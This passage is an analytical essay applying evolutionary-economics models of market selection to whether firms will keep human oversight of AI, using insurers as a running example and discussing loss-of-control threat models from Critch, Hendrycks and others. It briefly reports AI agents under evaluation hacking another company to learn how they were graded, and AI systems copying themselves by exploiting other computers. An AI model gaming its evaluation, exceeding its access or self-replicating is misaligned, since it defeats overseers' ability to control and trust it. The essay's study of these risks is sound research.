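Nelson and Winter used computer models of this kind to study technical progress and the growth of large firms. Some runs began with sixteen identical firms, others with a group of innovators and a group of imitators. No new firms could enter. Each firm kept the same policy on research spending throughout, so the industry's average policy could change only through selection. They also asked whether society must accept concentrated industries in return for innovation. In their simulations, concentration was not inevitable. It was lower where firms imitated one another and higher where technology advanced quickly.

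Those results have opposing implications for human control. Rapid technical change would tend to leave a few large insurers, and large firms hold back from expanding, which helps costly practices survive. Easy imitation would keep more firms in the market and put them under stronger competitive pressure, and it would also let them copy a rival's decision to do without reviewers.

In 1983 Winter added new entrants and compared two runs, which were illustrations rather than a systematic experiment. The settings favoured innovation by newcomers in one run and by established firms in the other. The two simulated histories differed much as Joseph Schumpeter's early and late accounts of capitalism do. His early account credited innovation mainly to outsiders who found new firms, and his later one to the laboratories of large companies. If unsupervised software spreads through newcomers, established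 insurers may keep their reviewers until they go out of business, as their customers move to new insurers that never had reviewers. If it spreads through established firms, the existing insurers survive and eliminate their reviewers' jobs.

### The replicator equation and selection strength

Later evolutionary economists often leave out capital and investment and write the effect of selection directly. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, give the form that Gerald Silverberg and others introduced in 1988 and that Stanley Metcalfe's models share. A firm's market share changes in proportion to its present size and to some increasing function of its advantage over the industry average. With the simplest such function, the replicator equation is

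Δsᵢ = β × (aᵢ − ā) × sᵢ

where sᵢ is the firm's market share, aᵢ its productivity (in percentage terms, say) and ā the average over all firms, weighted by market share. Firms above the average gain exactly what the others lose. The average also moves. A firm that never changes falls further behind as better firms take over the market, so its share shrinks at an increasing rate.

β is selection strength, the extra yearly growth a firm gets from a given cost or productivity advantage. In the table, a 5 per cent cost advantage made the two insurers' growth rates differ by about 3.5 percentage points a quarter, or 14 a year, which puts β close to 3. As Dosi and colleagues point out, Nelson and Winter's firms and the replicator equation thus lead to the same prediction, provided that firms fund their investment at least partly from their own profits.

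The effect of a control cost depends on β as much as on the size of the cost. Suppose two insurers start with half the market each and one bears a control cost of 5 per cent. With a β of 3, its share falls to a tenth in about 15 years. With a β of 1 this takes 44 years, and with a β of 0.1 it takes more than four centuries. If the control were an audit team that costs 0.06 per cent, the same fall would take over a thousand years even with a β of 3. Dosi and colleagues' own estimates, for manufacturing in four countries, suggest that selection is weak.

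The equation leaves out search altogether. A small β would therefore say little about how soon insurers will drop their reviewers by choice.

### Human sign-off as a routine

*What is routine dynamics*, a handbook chapter on this line of research, describes a firm's capabilities as bundles of routines. Winter argued in 1991, in a passage that Tokumaru quotes, that whoever copies a firm's success may also copy its blunders. Imitators cannot tell which part of the bundle produced the profit. They may hire reviewers who earn them nothing because the most admired insurer has people approve every claim, or dismiss reviewers whose work covered their cost because that insurer has none.

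In a firm that is doing well, sign-off may last because nobody examines it. Returns are above average, so nothing sets off a search, and the truce discourages anyone from starting one. This protection has little to do with the merits of human control, and it ends when results turn bad, for example after a flood or a fall in the stock market. Managers then look for savings, and the accounts show the reviewers' wages but not the payments they prevented.

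That asymmetry is an inference from the theory, and it could be wrong for a particular firm. An insurer searching for new routines after a scandal over wrongly refused claims would probably add reviewers. And if firms in trouble drift towards the industry average, as in Winter's rule, an insurer that has automated all its approvals and then does badly would bring back some human reviewers when most other insurers still use them.

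The theory does not establish which of these cases is typical. It does not specify the strength of selection, the odds of successful imitation, or whether human sign-off lowers productivity at all. Winter chose his figures for plausibility and simplicity, without trying to represent any actual industry. If human control reduced costs instead of raising them, or if the first search were slightly luckier, both insurers or neither could end up with reviewers.

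## The claim that selection will remove human control from firms that use AI

Nelson and Winter's equations allow human control to spread or to disappear, depending on what it costs and how easily firms copy one another. Several writers on the dangers of AI expect it to disappear. They don't set the argument out step by step, but between them they supply five premises:

1. Firms differ in how much they delegate to AI.
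2. Delegating more lowers a firm's costs or lets it act faster.
3. The advantage lasts, and firms pass on the practice that produces it.
4. Market share follows the advantage.
5. No law or agreement stops firms from delegating.

If all five hold, people control a shrinking share of an industry's decisions, even if most managers would rather keep people in charge. The argument is persuasive in large part because it doesn't depend on hostile software or reckless owners.

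The fullest version of this claim is the story of a "production web" in Critch's (2021) *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and firms that make little use of it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web. Their board members can no longer tell whether these firms serve people. The story goes on to human extinction, but the claim about firms depends only on the first half.

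Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In the first, managers' jobs go first. In the second, engineers' jobs do. In the third, banks and regulators adapt for a while. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person tries to catch up. Similarly, one insurer that kept its reviewers would not change the industry's direction.

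### The evidence for each premise

Hardly anyone disputes that firms differ in how much they delegate. Hendrycks makes the stronger claim that AI agents themselves will differ. He expects companies to adapt them to different tasks, and some to tell their agents not to break the law while others tell them only not to get caught. He contrasts this with a scenario in which one well-meaning laboratory dominates the supply of AI, which he thinks is highly improbable. Even then, firms could differ in how much they delegate, since two insurers can license the same software and only one of them keep human reviewers.

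The case that delegation saves money or time rests mostly on what machines can do. Hendrycks notes that processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI that thought that much faster would do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking every second. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while people need years of training. Employers also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for their workers, with few equivalents for AI. None of these comparisons measures how much human control costs a firm. Paying a claim two days sooner helps an insurer only if customers care about the delay, and social contributions hardly matter to a firm whose human control consists of six auditors.

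Critch adds a reason to expect control cost to rise. Suppose an insurer's staff take two days to approve a contract with a garage. The delay costs the insurer nothing while other insurers are just as slow. If most insurers and garages come to settle terms in seconds, garages may stop waiting for this insurer, and its control cost might go from 1 per policy to 8 without any change in the staff's pay. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same process, in which firms need more AI just to keep up with the pace that AI has set. If control cost does rise in this way, measurements taken while most firms still have people in charge would understate what human control will cost later.

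Hendrycks also appeals to the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later programs learned by playing against themselves, and large language models gained abilities that their developers had not expected. Developers accepted less understanding of their systems in return for better performance. This is evidence about how laboratories design AI, and it bears on other firms only indirectly, in that reviewers who can't tell why the software refused a claim are less able to correct it.

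On whether the advantage lasts, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect people to lose the skills they would need to take charge again, while the cost of switching the systems off keeps growing. The loss of skills fits Nelson and Winter's account, in which skills fade without use. Hendrycks relies more on copying, and expects firms with less capable AI to imitate firms with better AI. Copying spreads delegation, which supports the argument, but market selection acts on differences between firms, and copying removes them. If every insurer copied the cheapest one within a year, human control could vanish with hardly any change in market share.

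Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how strong selection is. Hendrycks writes that companies that resist will be outcompeted. Kulveit and colleagues are more cautious about the size of the disadvantage, and add that investors will prefer businesses that can expand without relying on people. Hendrycks's most detailed example of competition outside biology is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Microsoft survived and moved to a new browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. The losing product disappeared because its maker imitated the winner. If human control disappeared in the same way, it would be because firms changed their practices rather than because they failed.

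Hendrycks accepts that coordination could stop the process but thinks it would have to be global and unprecedented. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulators to be slower than AI developers, and firms to use their growing wealth to influence policy. In Critch's third version, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that states would keep to a voluntary pause in AI development, because none could verify what the others were doing. Their argument is about military rivals, whereas an insurance regulator can inspect the insurers in its own country. The weakness of treaties is therefore little evidence against a national rule that a person must decide each claim.

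### How much depends on selection, and how much on foresight

In much of what these writers describe, managers give up control while their firms are doing well. In Hendrycks's scenario, a company whose AI has targeted advertisements successfully for a year realizes it would be more efficient to let the AI plan whole campaigns. Companies then give such systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money. Critch says it makes no difference whether automated banks replace the old ones or the old ones automate themselves. He is right about the end result, but figures on bank failures would include only the banks that were replaced.

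Kulveit and colleagues describe one mechanism that doesn't require selection, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over the work. Suppose an insurer stops training new claims reviewers for this reason, and 10 per cent of its reviewers leave each year. It has 59 per cent of them left after five years and 35 per cent after ten. It may then have too few people to check the software properly, even if checking would have paid for itself throughout.

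In most of these accounts, managers delegate because they expect to lose business otherwise. If selection is in fact weak, a manager who wants to keep the human reviewers can pay for them out of profit for a long time, as Becker's argument about budgets implies. But weak selection doesn't give managers a reason to keep the reviewers, and a manager who wants the extra profit will dismiss them anyway.

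The argument from foresight also needs fewer premises than the argument from selection, which needs five. Someone who gave each of the five an 80 per cent chance, and thought them independent, would give all five together only 33 per cent. The argument from foresight needs only that the law lets managers drop human control and that they believe it costs money, in which case they will drop it on their own initiative. That belief can be false. If human control actually saves money, selection would work against the firms that dropped it, and whether that restored human control would depend on how strong selection was.

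### The objection that people breed AI systems

Hendrycks also concludes that competition will favour selfish AI agents, meaning agents that spread themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or don't let them reproduce, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Similarly, people decided which system to develop and release after GPT-4, which did not compete in the wild and leave GPT-5 as its offspring. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

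Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree on that point, but they object that he defines selection broadly enough to include breeding and then predicts the traits that unguided selection produces.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition might override the breeders' wishes, and answer with the examples of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has far more uses and engineers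 understand its workings less well.

This is a good objection to the prediction that AI will be selfish, but it doesn't answer most of the claim about firms. An insurer can pick the most obedient software on the market and still let it pay every claim unsupervised. The software's obedience even makes that more tempting. The insurer's managers would keep coarse control, because they choose which system makes the decisions. But they have that control only as long as they can change systems in practice, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt.

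The breeders also compete with each other. If an insurer that chooses cautious software loses its customers to one that doesn't, the cautious choice disappears even though people made every choice. Caution survived in aviation because passengers and regulators rewarded it, so the aviation case counts against the premises that control costs money and that no rule will protect it. Pan Am's bankruptcy, if anything, supports the premise that firms with a disadvantage shrink or close.

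### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's reply

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralized and complete. Boudry replied in a published commentary that they had overstated how close the dangerous kind of evolution is.

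In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong too. People can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a fault makes claims software pay out a ruinous sum once in ten million claims. An insurer that tested the software on 100,000 past claims would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault. The insurer could then go years without trouble and, like Alchian's lucky firms, look better run than a rival that paid for reviewers.

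Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), largely grants the point about outward behaviour, but replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less comforting for a firm, because a fault in its software is present in every copy, not just in one animal. Selecting for one trait can also change another. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues found that charging AI agents for the text they produced made the population less accurate.

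Müller and colleagues also mention a trade-off between an AI system's usefulness and people's ability to control it. Applied to firms, this is the premise that human control has a cost, which they don't measure in their reply. Their remaining evidence is that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry agrees with them that releasing self-replicating agents should be banned. The claim about firms doesn't depend on self-replication, since insurers install claims software on purpose.

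Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Within a firm, one could count the software changes a person approves and measure how long restoring the previous version would take.

### The premises that economic evidence can test

Data on firms are most useful for testing whether firms with a cost advantage gain market share. The replicator equation shows how strong selection would have to be to remove human control. If two insurers start with equal shares and only one keeps people in charge, the cost of control would have to be about 7 per cent for that insurer to fall to a tenth of the market within ten years at a selection strength of 3, and 22 per cent at a strength of 1. At a strength of 0.1, the cost would have to be 220 per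 cent, so selection alone could not plausibly have this effect in ten years. Economists can estimate selection strength from how fast low-cost and high-cost firms grow, without any data on AI.

Researchers can also measure how much costs differ within an industry and for how long. If insurers whose costs differ by 20 per cent have competed for decades, human control that adds 5 per cent to costs will seldom decide by itself which of them survives. Studies of how quickly firms copy better methods can help establish whether a cost advantage lasts and whether managers would drop human control to match their competitors.

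Whether delegation lowers costs is harder to test with existing data, because productivity statistics don't separate human control from human labour. Researchers would need to compare similar firms that do and don't give people the power to stop decisions, and count the losses those people prevent as well as their pay. Those who argue that firms do better with people in charge mainly dispute the premise that delegation lowers costs. Whether the law leaves firms free to delegate depends mainly on statutes and contracts, though economic evidence can show what happens to firms that must obey a costly rule when their competitors don't.

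## The claim that selection favours firms that keep people in charge

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that delegating more to AI lowers a firm's costs. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, so firms have a commercial reason to keep people in charge. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades and firms to find new ways to control AI as they adopt it.

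They agree with Hendrycks that a firm loses most of the benefit of automation if a person has to approve everything the software does. They argue that either the reviewer then starts approving things without properly checking them, or a less safe competitor wins. They treat this as one extreme and leaving safety decisions entirely to the AI as the other, and they favour something in between. So they would probably expect the insurer that reads every claim to lose business, and the insurer with a six-person audit team to keep it.

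Some firms are already reorganizing work around the control of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The software company ClickUp cut close to a quarter of its staff, ThePrint reports, and its chief executive wants people to manage thousands of AI agents and review their output. But if each person is responsible for hundreds of agents, that review may be as brief as twenty seconds per claim.

Radiology is a weaker example than it looks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to the magazine Prospect. In slides drawn from the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan says the profession's growth doesn't seem to come from anything radiologists do better than AI. The employment figures also don't show whether a radiologist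 can overrule the software, or whether a hospital that let the software decide would make more money.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much control the forecast leaves to people. Its author understands Narayanan to expect AI to take over most decisions, even from the head of a company like Apple. That person could still be in control, but the AI's decisions become harder to stop or change as they multiply and build on earlier ones.

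In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If the gap lasts, human control should be worth most where mistakes take a long time to show. An insurer can check a sample of last month's payments fairly cheaply, but may need ten years to learn whether insuring houses on a particular coast was wise.

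### Reliability and accountability

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a more general reason why a costly practice might survive. Every organization spends money on maintaining its own structure as well as on production. *Organizational Ecology* explains that Hannan and Freeman thought organizations exist despite this expense because they have two competencies. One is reliability, meaning that customers can be fairly certain of the quality and timing of what they get. The other is accountability, the ability to document decisions and reconstruct how the organization reached them. They argued that selection favours organizations that have both.

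Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a health-care provider that can show its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. Similarly, an insurer that has a record of who refused a claim and why is better placed in court than one that can only report the software's score.

But accountability in this sense doesn't require a person to decide. Software can record every input and output more completely than a tired reviewer would, though it may not provide a reason that a judge or a customer will accept. Hannan and Freeman's argument therefore supports human control only where people explain their decisions better than machines do, and that advantage could shrink.

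According to the theory, an organization also needs to keep much the same structure from year to year to be reliable and accountable, which makes it hard to change. Attempts to change its core make failure more likely. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers also has to rebuild its appeals procedure, its training and its dealings with garages, and it may fail as a result. This gives existing human control some protection even when it costs money. However, a new insurer that never had reviewers doesn't face this risk, and its structure will be just as hard to change later.

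### When control pays for itself

These arguments can be put as a single condition. Control survives if the expected loss it prevents, plus any extra that customers pay for it, exceeds what it costs:

(p₀ − p₁) × L + m > c

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a ruinous mistake without control, and p₁ is the chance with it. L is what the firm loses if the mistake happens, m is the extra yearly revenue from customers who want a human decision, and c is the firm's yearly spending on control.

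Take a firm worth 150 that spends 2 a year on control and would lose everything in a disaster. If control cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 2, it saves 1.5 a year on average and does not pay. If it cuts the chance from 3 per cent to 1, it saves 3 and does. After subtracting these savings, control cost is 0.5 a year in the first case and minus 1 in the second. (Averages can understate how much ruin matters to a firm that reinvests its profits, which is a matter for formal models of long-run growth.)

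The break-even point is a cut of 1.33 percentage points in the risk of ruin. Hardly any firm could measure its risk that precisely, so two competent managers with the same facts could reasonably make opposite choices.

Customers could make up the shortfall in the first case by paying more for human control. If the firm has revenue of 50 a year, a price 1 per cent higher would be enough, because it would bring in 0.5. Some people might well pay that to have a doctor, rather than a program, decide whether they need an operation. But they usually can't see whether the doctor who signed the letter read the file. A competitor whose doctors sign without reading can charge the same price and spend less, so firms may gain more from appearing to keep people in charge than from doing it. If customers mainly want a quick answer, m is negative.

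### Liability and insurance

Liability increases L by making the firm pay for harm to others. Courts often judge negligence by a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. This is nearly the same as the condition above, except that it counts everyone's losses. A firm that expects to pay full damages therefore has a reason to adopt any form of control that the formula would require.

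In practice the pressure is weaker. Tschider writes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people injured by AI companies' unsafe products have very few legal remedies. Liability can also discourage human control. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that law regularly affects whether people stay in a decision process or leave it. If courts blamed hospitals whenever a doctor overruled software that turned out to be right, hospitals would discourage doctors from overruling it. A firm might also keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame.

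Firms buy liability insurance, and its terms also affect whether human control is profitable. Suppose a policy would cover 100 of the 150 that a disaster costs, at a premium that is the same with or without human control. The firm then bears only 50, so cutting the chance of disaster by two percentage points saves it 1 a year, which is less than the 2 that control costs. If the insurer instead lowers the premium to match the lower risk, the firm saves another 2 a year, and control is as profitable as before. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends premiums of this kind, tied to safety standards and certification, and compares them to the discounts that car insurers offer for safe driving.

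Much of the insurance market in 2026 works more crudely. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves it open to dispute who would pay. Others now exclude it. An exclusion puts the full 150 back on the firm, so it ought to give the firm more reason to keep people in charge, but only if the firm knows about it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies while most policyholders haven't checked their cover.

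Insurance may also reward control by software. *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) features Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. If such monitoring alone cut the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, human reviewers who catch the same mistakes would save the firm nothing. Selection would then favour careful firms, some of which might have nobody in charge of the decisions.

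### Harm to outsiders and firms that cannot pay

A firm has little commercial reason to prevent harm that it will never pay for. In 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known control methods would have prevented this. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also note that the public reaction was fierce although the harm was fairly small, so carelessness may hurt a firm even without a lawsuit. Still, the incident counts against their original argument, because one of the best-funded firms in the industry skipped available precautions.

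Liability does little to prevent harm that exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose that in the first case above, where control cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the disaster would also do 3,000 of damage to other people. Control is therefore worth 30 a year to them, fifteen times what it costs. But even if every victim sues and wins, the owners lose only their 150, because shareholders aren't personally liable for the firm's debts. Control still saves the owners only 1.5 a year, so they drop it.

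Poorer firms have even less reason to be careful. A newcomer worth 30, with the same risks and spending on control, would save only 0.6 a year by cutting the chance of disaster by two percentage points, compared with 3 for the established firm worth 150. Unsupervised software may therefore spread first through firms with little to lose, and their lower costs put pressure on the others.

### Rare disasters

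Scientific American calculates from official statistics that human drivers in the United States have one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours, which is 411 years of continuous driving. The owner of one self-driving car would never learn from experience whether it was safer than a human driver. An operator with a thousand cars always on the road would have a fatal crash about every five months if its cars were only as safe as human drivers. Injuries are about sixty times as common as fatal crashes, and regulators can act on them earlier. A large firm therefore finds out about many rare mistakes quickly, and market selection can work against firms that make them.

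When one mistake ends the firm, however, luck can favour the careless, as in Alchian's account. An industry might have ten firms with human control, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin, and ten without it, each with a 3 per cent chance. Control is worthwhile in this industry because it costs a firm 2 a year and saves it 3 on average. Yet the chance is nearly one in four that after ten years the careless group will have lost no more firms than the careful one. Each surviving careless firm will also have saved 20 by going without control. Managers looking for a practice to copy could easily pick the wrong one.

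Firms can also misread their own records, as in Hendrycks's scenario. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says organizations are already skipping human oversight because "it worked last time". Willison compares this to the complacency partly blamed for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Software that makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers

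The benefit of human control also depends on how accurate the software is. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 300 of the mistakes (60 per cent) but wrongly overturn 95 of the correct decisions (1 per cent), so on balance they prevent 205 mistakes. If the software improves until it gets only 100 wrong, reviewers working at the same rates correct 60 mistakes and overturn 99 correct decisions. On balance they now add 39 mistakes, and the insurer still has to pay their wages.

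The insurer could respond by sending reviewers only the claims on which the software is least certain. If 500 such claims included 80 of the 100 mistakes, reviewers would correct 48 mistakes and introduce about 4 new ones, with a twentieth of the work of reviewing every claim. This depends on the software being uncertain about the claims it gets wrong, and no person would see the other 9,500 claims. Someone would still have to watch for faults that affect many claims at once, for instance after an update.

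Kapoor and colleagues wouldn't defend human review that makes results worse. They criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of preserving the status quo for its own sake. So even people who expect humans to remain in control accept that people should stop making the individual decisions in some tasks.

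## What formal models show about which firms selection favours

Some people expect selection to remove human control, and others expect it to reward control. They disagree about which firms will be more profitable, but both usually assume that selection favours the more profitable firms. Economists have tried to prove this assumption, and the proofs need more conditions than Friedman stated.

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that Friedman's defence of profit maximization was incomplete. If economists believe that firms maximize profits because selection works against those that don't, he argued, they should "postulate that basis itself" and work out what follows, since selection might produce maximizers only in some circumstances. Blume and Easley quote Koopmans in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) and build a model that starts from selection, as he proposed.

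Winter had already shown, first alone and later with Nelson, that profit maximizers can come to dominate an industry. Blume and Easley explain in their 2007 survey that this result assumes that prices are fixed, that every firm can use the same technology and that firms grow by reinvesting their profits. With a fixed price, the ranking of firms never changes. Nelson and Winter knew that the ranking might depend on market conditions, but did not analyse that case in general.

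### When growth changes prices

In Blume and Easley's model, each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow or invest in other firms. The owner divides each period's revenue between personal spending and supplies for the next period, and prices depend on what all the firms produce. The result partly supports Friedman, because if two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher rate of return, the other firm's share of the industry's capital shrinks to zero.

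If the owners differ in patience, the less profitable firm can outgrow the more profitable one. Suppose the insurer without reviewers earns 15 per cent a year and its owner puts 90 per cent of each year's revenue back into the business. It then grows by 3.5 per cent a year. The insurer with reviewers earns only 10 per cent, but its more patient owner puts back 95 per cent, so it grows by 4.5 per cent and slowly overtakes its rival. Its faster growth comes entirely from the owner's higher reinvestment, which more than offsets the cost of the reviewers.

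When prices change, selection can even eliminate efficient firms and keep inefficient ones. Blume and Easley imagine customers who want two goods, x and y, in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Four firms turn the same input into different mixtures of the two goods. Firms 1 and 2 are efficient, because dividing the input between them can yield more of both goods than firm 3 or firm 4 could make from it. Yet if customers are rigid enough about the proportions, only firms 3 and 4 survive. The table applies their equations to one such case, in which prices alternate between two levels.

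| Firm | Output from one unit of input | Growth of capital share when x is dear | Growth of capital share when y is dear | Change over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 of x, 0.10 of y | × 2.01 | × 0.49 | −1% |
| 2 | 0.05 of x, 1.00 of y | × 0.31 | × 1.80 | −44% |
| 3 | 0.90 of x, 0.15 of y | × 1.82 | × 0.55 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 of x, 0.70 of y | × 0.74 | × 1.35 | 0 |

When x is scarce and expensive, firms that produce mostly x grow. In the next period they produce a glut of x, and y becomes expensive. Firm 1 has the highest average growth of the four, but its share doubles and then slightly more than halves, so it ends a little smaller than it began. Firms 3 and 4 produce more even mixtures, so they have milder swings and keep their place in the industry. If firms 1 and 2 merged and one manager divided the input between them, they would drive out the other two. But an entrepreneur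 who discovered firm 1's method in an industry of only firms 3 and 4 could lose everything, even if they started with a third of the industry's capital.

This is little help to an insurer with reviewers. It sells the same policy as its rival, and a firm with costs of 95 has an advantage over one with costs of 100 at any price. In Blume and Easley's examples, the industry also settles down with only efficient firms left when customers are willing to replace one good with the other. Firms that keep human control could gain from changing prices mainly where they sell something customers need alongside what automated firms sell. For instance, if automated clinics made diagnosis very cheap, more patients might seek treatment, and clinics where a doctor decides on the treatment could charge more.

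Saint-Paul's *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* models firms that have different ratios of labour to capital and do not choose those ratios. In the model, stronger selection brings the mix of firms closer to the best one at a given date but tends to make the whole economy less stable.

### Profit maximizers that run out of money

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) study firms whose earnings depend partly on luck and which fail when their reserves reach zero. They define profit as the expected total of all future dividends, with later dividends counting for less. They reject a definition based on earnings, because a firm that maximized its earnings would never pay its owners anything.

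A firm that maximizes profit in this sense pays no dividends until its reserves reach a certain level, and then pays out everything above it. Larger reserves make bankruptcy less likely, but each addition helps less than the one before, and at some point the owners would rather have the money. Because reserves never rise above that level, a long enough run of bad years will use them up, and such a run is certain to happen given unlimited time.

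A firm that pays out less may never fail. If it earns m a year on average and pays steady dividends of w, with w less than m, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

where y is its reserves and s is the variance of its yearly earnings. At a price of 103, the insurer with reviewers earns 3 million a year on its million policies, and it has reserves of 12 million. Suppose its yearly earnings have a standard deviation of 4 million, which makes s equal to 16. If it pays out 2 million a year, it has a 78 per cent chance of lasting forever, and if it pays out 1 million, the chance is 95 per cent. If it pays out all 3 million, it is certain to fail eventually.

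Failure can take a long time, however. With interest at 5 per cent, Dutta and Radner's formulas imply that the same insurer, run to maximize profit, would hold reserves of up to about 16 million and last about 316 years on average. With a standard deviation of 10 million, it would last only about 38 years. The theorem therefore has little practical importance except in risky industries.

The most productive firms can earn more than investors require, unless others can copy them instantly, so their managers can keep part of the difference in reserve and still attract investment. As new firms enter, the profit maximizers among them keep failing, while the cautious firms that never fail accumulate. After a long time, practically none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers, which is the opposite of Friedman's conclusion.

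Dutta and Radner's proof covers competition for capital but not for customers, and it leaves out takeovers, which could remove managers who hoard. They also mention an earlier model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which cautious firms become the majority but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. An industry could similarly have ninety insurers with human reviewers and ten without. If the ten wrote most of the policies, software would make most of the industry's decisions even though most firms had human control.

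Cautious firms do not necessarily keep people in charge either, because they survive by saving money and reviewers cost money. In the formula, reviewers lower m by 5 million a year, so they improve the chance of survival only if they also greatly reduce s. For example, if both insurers have reserves of 12 million and pay dividends of 2 million, and the standard deviation of earnings is 4 million for the insurer with reviewers, the one without them is less likely to survive only if its own standard deviation is above about 9.8 million.

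### Average growth and typical growth

Risk also matters for firms in no danger of bankruptcy. Suppose two firms reinvest everything, and each is equally likely to have a good or a bad year. The cautious firm gains 30 per cent in a good year and loses 20 per cent in a bad one, an average gain of 5 per cent. One year of each multiplies its size by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, so it typically grows by about 2 per cent a year. The bold firm gains 60 per cent or loses 45 per cent, an average gain of 7.5 per cent. But one year of each multiplies its size by 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88, so it typically shrinks by about 6 per cent a year. After ten good years and ten bad ones, the cautious firm has grown by 48 per cent and the bold firm has shrunk by 72 per cent, although the bold firm has the higher expected profit.

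Blume and Easley conjecture that selection under uncertainty favours the rules with the highest expected logarithm of revenue. In this example, that measure corresponds to typical growth. The same compounding removed firm 1 from the industry with two goods.

A firm under human control resembles the cautious firm if that control prevents very large losses while giving up some gains. If people must approve each new region an insurer covers, it will expand more slowly in good years, but it may also avoid insuring a coast where a storm ruins its rivals. Reviewers who catch frequent small errors don't narrow the range of results much. If control only took 3 percentage points off every year's result, the cautious firm would gain 27 per cent or lose 23 per cent, and would typically shrink by about 1 per cent a year. People can also widen the range, as when a chief executive overrules the software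 to make a large bet. And an insurer can limit its losses without keeping people in charge, by buying reinsurance or capping what the software may pay.

But an industry can grow in total while its typical firm shrinks. Of a thousand bold firms with independent luck, about 20 would have at least fifteen good years in twenty and grow at least 58-fold. Those few would hold more than half of the group's capital, and the thousand together would probably have outgrown a thousand cautious firms. Bold firms would then do more of the industry's business, even though most of them had shrunk.

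The outcome differs if the bold firms have their good and bad years together, perhaps because they all license the same faulty claims software. The whole group then fares like a single bold firm and typically shrinks. This kind of selection therefore favours human control most when the firms without it share a weakness.

### Who supplies the capital

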